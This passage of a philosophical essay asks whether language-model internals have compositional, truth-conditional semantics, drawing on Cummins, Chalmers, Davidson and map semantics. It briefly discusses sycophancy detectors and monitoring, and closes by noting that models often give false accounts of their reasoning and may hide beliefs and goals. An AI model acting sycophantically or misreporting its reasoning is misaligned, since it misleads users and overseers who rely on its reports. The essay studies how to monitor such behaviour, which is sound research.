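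Another feature is active when the model is being sycophantic. As Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may not represent anything. It could still be a useful warning of sycophancy.

A single detector is less useful when the danger depends on how concepts combine. One that responds to "build" and "weapon" might give the same warning for a model that plans to build a weapon and a model that refuses to. A researcher could train more detectors for refusals, quotations, and fictional characters who build weapons, but the list would keep growing. Open-ended monitoring therefore needs general rules for how concepts combine, though someone worried about one well-defined behaviour may never need them.

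### Knowledge does not combine as reference does

The argument also assumes that internal states have truth conditions, which the philosopher Robert Cummins doubts even for people. In *Truth and Meaning* (2002), he asks what someone needs to have in their head to understand the word "elevator". He answers that it takes some basic knowledge, for example that elevators are small rooms that move up and down a shaft and that people call them with a button. He concludes that a concept is a body of knowledge. On his view, the concept of an elevator has elevators as its topic, as a book might, but doesn't refer to them.

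Bodies of knowledge don't combine by Tarski's rules. Adding what you know about stripes to what you know about fish doesn't give you knowledge of striped fish. Negation is even less promising, because denying everything you know about fish wouldn't tell you about things that aren't fish.

Cummins also thinks that a mental symbol with a referent would explain very little. To milk a cow, someone has to recognise the cow and find its udder, but a symbol that only refers to cows contains no information about what cows look like. At most, it could signal that the cow has been found or call up the knowledge needed for these tasks.

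He suggested that networks store such knowledge in their connections, as know-how. But he admitted that nobody knew how a network could combine its knowledge of brown with its knowledge of shoes just long enough to understand "brown shoe". If it learned an association between them, it would then have to unlearn it. The binding experiments have since answered part of this question by showing that a transformer can link a colour to a shape for the length of one text without changing its weights.

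Cummins gives good reason to doubt that a list of referents would explain what a model can do. But a network's internal state could have both a referent and associated knowledge. "Brown shoe" applies to whatever is both brown and a shoe, regardless of where anyone's knowledge of brown shoes comes from. Similarly, when researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California features, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Saying that the features stood for U.S. states helps explain this change, and the model's knowledge of their capitals explains the rest.

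### Maps have rules too

Cummins's other objection is that maps, pictures and patterns of activation are more or less accurate, rather than true or false. Two pictures may not even be comparable in accuracy if one gets the shapes right and the other the colours. Cummins once thought that a picture expresses a proposition by dividing possible situations into those it fits and those it doesn't. He gave this up because accuracy comes in degrees and along several dimensions, so the situations don't divide sharply. Chalmers is more permissive and counts a mouse's map-like representation of places as a propositional attitude in a broad sense, allowing its content to be a spatial structure.

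A representation that is accurate only to a degree could still have a recursive semantics, since Logic Tensor Networks combine degrees of truth by fixed rules. An interpreter can also turn accuracy into truth by setting a tolerance. For example, a map either does or does not place every town within a kilometre of its real position. But the interpreter chooses the tolerance, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to that choice.

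Maps also follow regular rules. Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* that they have the same kind of compositional and recursive structure as language, and uses contour lines as an example. Suppose the innermost circle stands for a height of 100 metres, and each other circle for a height 10 metres lower than the one inside it. The seventh circle then stands for 40 metres, and the same two rules cover any number of circles.

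Blumson considers the objection that maps have no smallest parts. You can cut a map into pieces in many ways, and each piece that represents something seems to contain smaller pieces that do too. A rule that explained what each piece represents by what its parts represent would then never reach a starting point. Vectors raise a related problem, because an analyst can divide a vector into directions in endlessly many ways.

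Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, agrees that many maps are compositional but denies that they work like sentences. Rules determine what a seating chart represents from its markers and their positions, but no marker applies to another as a predicate applies to a name. *Predication and cartographic representation* describes another difference. If a map has a marker for mountains, leaving it off a location means that there are no mountains there, but leaving Tall(amber) off a list of sentences doesn't mean that Amber isn't tall.

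Such structures can make recursion unnecessary. Othello-GPT's representation of the board resembles a map. One rule for each of the 64 squares and one for combining them give the content of more than 10³⁰ arrangements, most of which could never occur in a game. These rules are compositional, but none applies to its own result. Lande's *Contours of Vision* develops a compositional semantics for part of the human visual system, where the representations are also not sentences.

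An interpreter who wants to cover unforeseen states therefore needs rules for interpreting wholes from their parts, but the rules don't have to be Tarski's. His clauses become useful when a network represents things that are hard to show on a map. For example, a seating chart can show that Amber sits by the window, but it has no ordinary way to show that either Amber or Bryan does, or that nobody sits next to an enemy.

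### Several schemes at once

A recursive theory may also fit a network on some inputs and fail on others. The models in the four-box experiment found an item partly by its position and partly by other cues, and the balance between them depended on where the item was in the list. When Claude inferred "Austin" from "Dallas", it used both an intermediate step through Texas and a shortcut that skipped that step.

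Chalmers gives another example from the model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not generate the tower's name when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called". "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome has the Eiffel Tower" are true in the same circumstances, so a system that worked from truth conditions should have treated them alike.

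If a network uses only a few schemes, and researchers can tell which one is active, they can write a theory for each, much as grammars list idioms separately from the general rules. The problem is harder when several schemes contribute to one answer, because there may be no fact about which semantics the underlying state has.

Inconsistent answers don't always indicate a problem with the semantics. People can hold contradictory beliefs while using their words with the same meanings. The edited model may likewise represent the tower's location uniformly but fail to retrieve it when given some prompts. Chalmers compares models whose answers depend on the prompt to people who are in between believing something and not believing it. To distinguish a retrieval failure from a semantic problem, researchers would have to find the state that represents the location and check whether it has the same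 effects across the prompts that produce inconsistent answers.

### Whether the demand is fair

It would be unreasonable to require a network to contain a statement of its own semantics. Most English speakers couldn't state the rules for "every", and the rules of a formal language are stated in a metalanguage.

Some theorists think that speakers know such rules tacitly. In *Meaning and Truth-Conditions*, Heck describes Richard Larson and Gabriel Segal's 1995 version of this view, on which the mind derives each sentence's truth condition from a truth theory. Heck defends a related view against Scott Soames's objection that it implausibly gives every competent speaker a concept of truth. This objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that a system's causal processes mirror a semantic rule, since that doesn't require a person or a network to have a concept of truth.

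The table compares the three cases.

| | Rule for wholes | Reference of parts | Rule contained in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal languages | Exact, and covers every expression | Someone declares it | No, a theorist states it from outside |
| People | Linguists have rules for much of language, with disputed cases | Disputed, though causal history probably matters | Not as a statement most speakers could give, but perhaps tacitly |
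| Networks | Some models follow one for some tasks | Disputed, unless an engineer declares it | Tacitly at most in ordinary networks, and the evidence is partial |

A critic might require a network to have rules as exact as a formal language's, to have reference that nobody stipulated, and to state its own rules. No known system meets the strictest version of all three requirements. Formal languages have exact rules because someone stipulated them, so they don't show how reference could arise without stipulation. People may have reference that nobody stipulated, but their rules are less exact.

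It can be fair to require more evidence of compositional reference from networks than from people. Researchers can record a network's activations and rerun it with any of them changed, whereas most of our evidence about other people's thoughts comes from their behaviour. We also have long experience of what people say and do after using a phrase correctly. A model that gives the same answers as a person may arrive at them differently, so its next answer is harder to predict.

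### Models, theories and designs

A trained network either follows a recursive rule or it doesn't, so anyone who demands one can only make it a condition of using the network. This makes sense where mistakes about reference would be harmful. A hospital might want evidence that a model interprets "the patient in the bed next to Amber's" by the same rule for every patient, including new ones. It could ask researchers to test the rule with interventions on descriptions longer than those they used to find it. There is less reason to require a general rule of every model, because a model without one could still be reliable on all the descriptions its users need.

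It is most reasonable to demand compositionality of the interpreter's theory. Pagin thinks Davidson meant this all along. When Pagin questioned whether compositionality had been justified, Davidson replied that he had always taken it as given that a theory of meaning is compositional. On Pagin's reading, Davidson's 1965 argument was that theories of meaning must show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their parts. Davidson was not trying to prove that they do.

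Such a theory doesn't need an object for every part. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives the example of the French expression "la mère de". We can say that "la mère de" followed by a name refers to the mother of whoever the name refers to. This is simpler than saying that the expression stands for a function, which is uninformative until we add that the function takes people to their mothers. An interpreter of a network could likewise give a rule for "mother of" without finding a vector that stands for motherhood.

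Correct truth conditions are not enough, as the philosopher John Foster argued in 1976. For example, "Tall" applies to a person if and only if that person is tall. If we change the end of this clause to "is tall and 2+3=5", every truth condition it yields is still correct, because 2+3 is 5. But a log based on the new clause would list a belief about arithmetic for a model that believes Bryan is tall. Heck discusses variants of this problem and argues that Davidson never showed how to exclude them. For networks, interventions might help. If changing the state changes the model's statements about Bryan's height but never its statements about sums, the shorter clause describes the state better.

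An interpreter's theory also has to specify what the simplest states refer to, which on many accounts depends on the network's surroundings. Chalmers uses Putnam's example of a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. The word "water" refers to that substance there and to H₂O here, even if a speaker there and a speaker here are internally alike. An interpreter who doesn't know the surroundings could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". This would make a log useful before anyone had solved the problem of grounding, but "clear" and "liquid" also need an interpretation.

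Someone could impose the rule directly only in future designs. Logic Tensor Networks show that this is possible, and their designers know how the value of a formula depends on its parts because they specified it. But someone has to supply the formulas, and nobody has shown that a system built this way could match a large language model at ordinary language. Engineers who attached such a system to a language model would also have to make sure that the model didn't reach its answers without using it.

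A less drastic design would use models that write out their reasoning, since their steps are already sentences. But Chalmers cites a 2023 finding by Miles Turpin and colleagues that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer. Written reasoning may also leave out beliefs and goals that affected the result. This design would meet the demand only if the model's later steps depended on the content of its sentences, which researchers could test by altering a written step.
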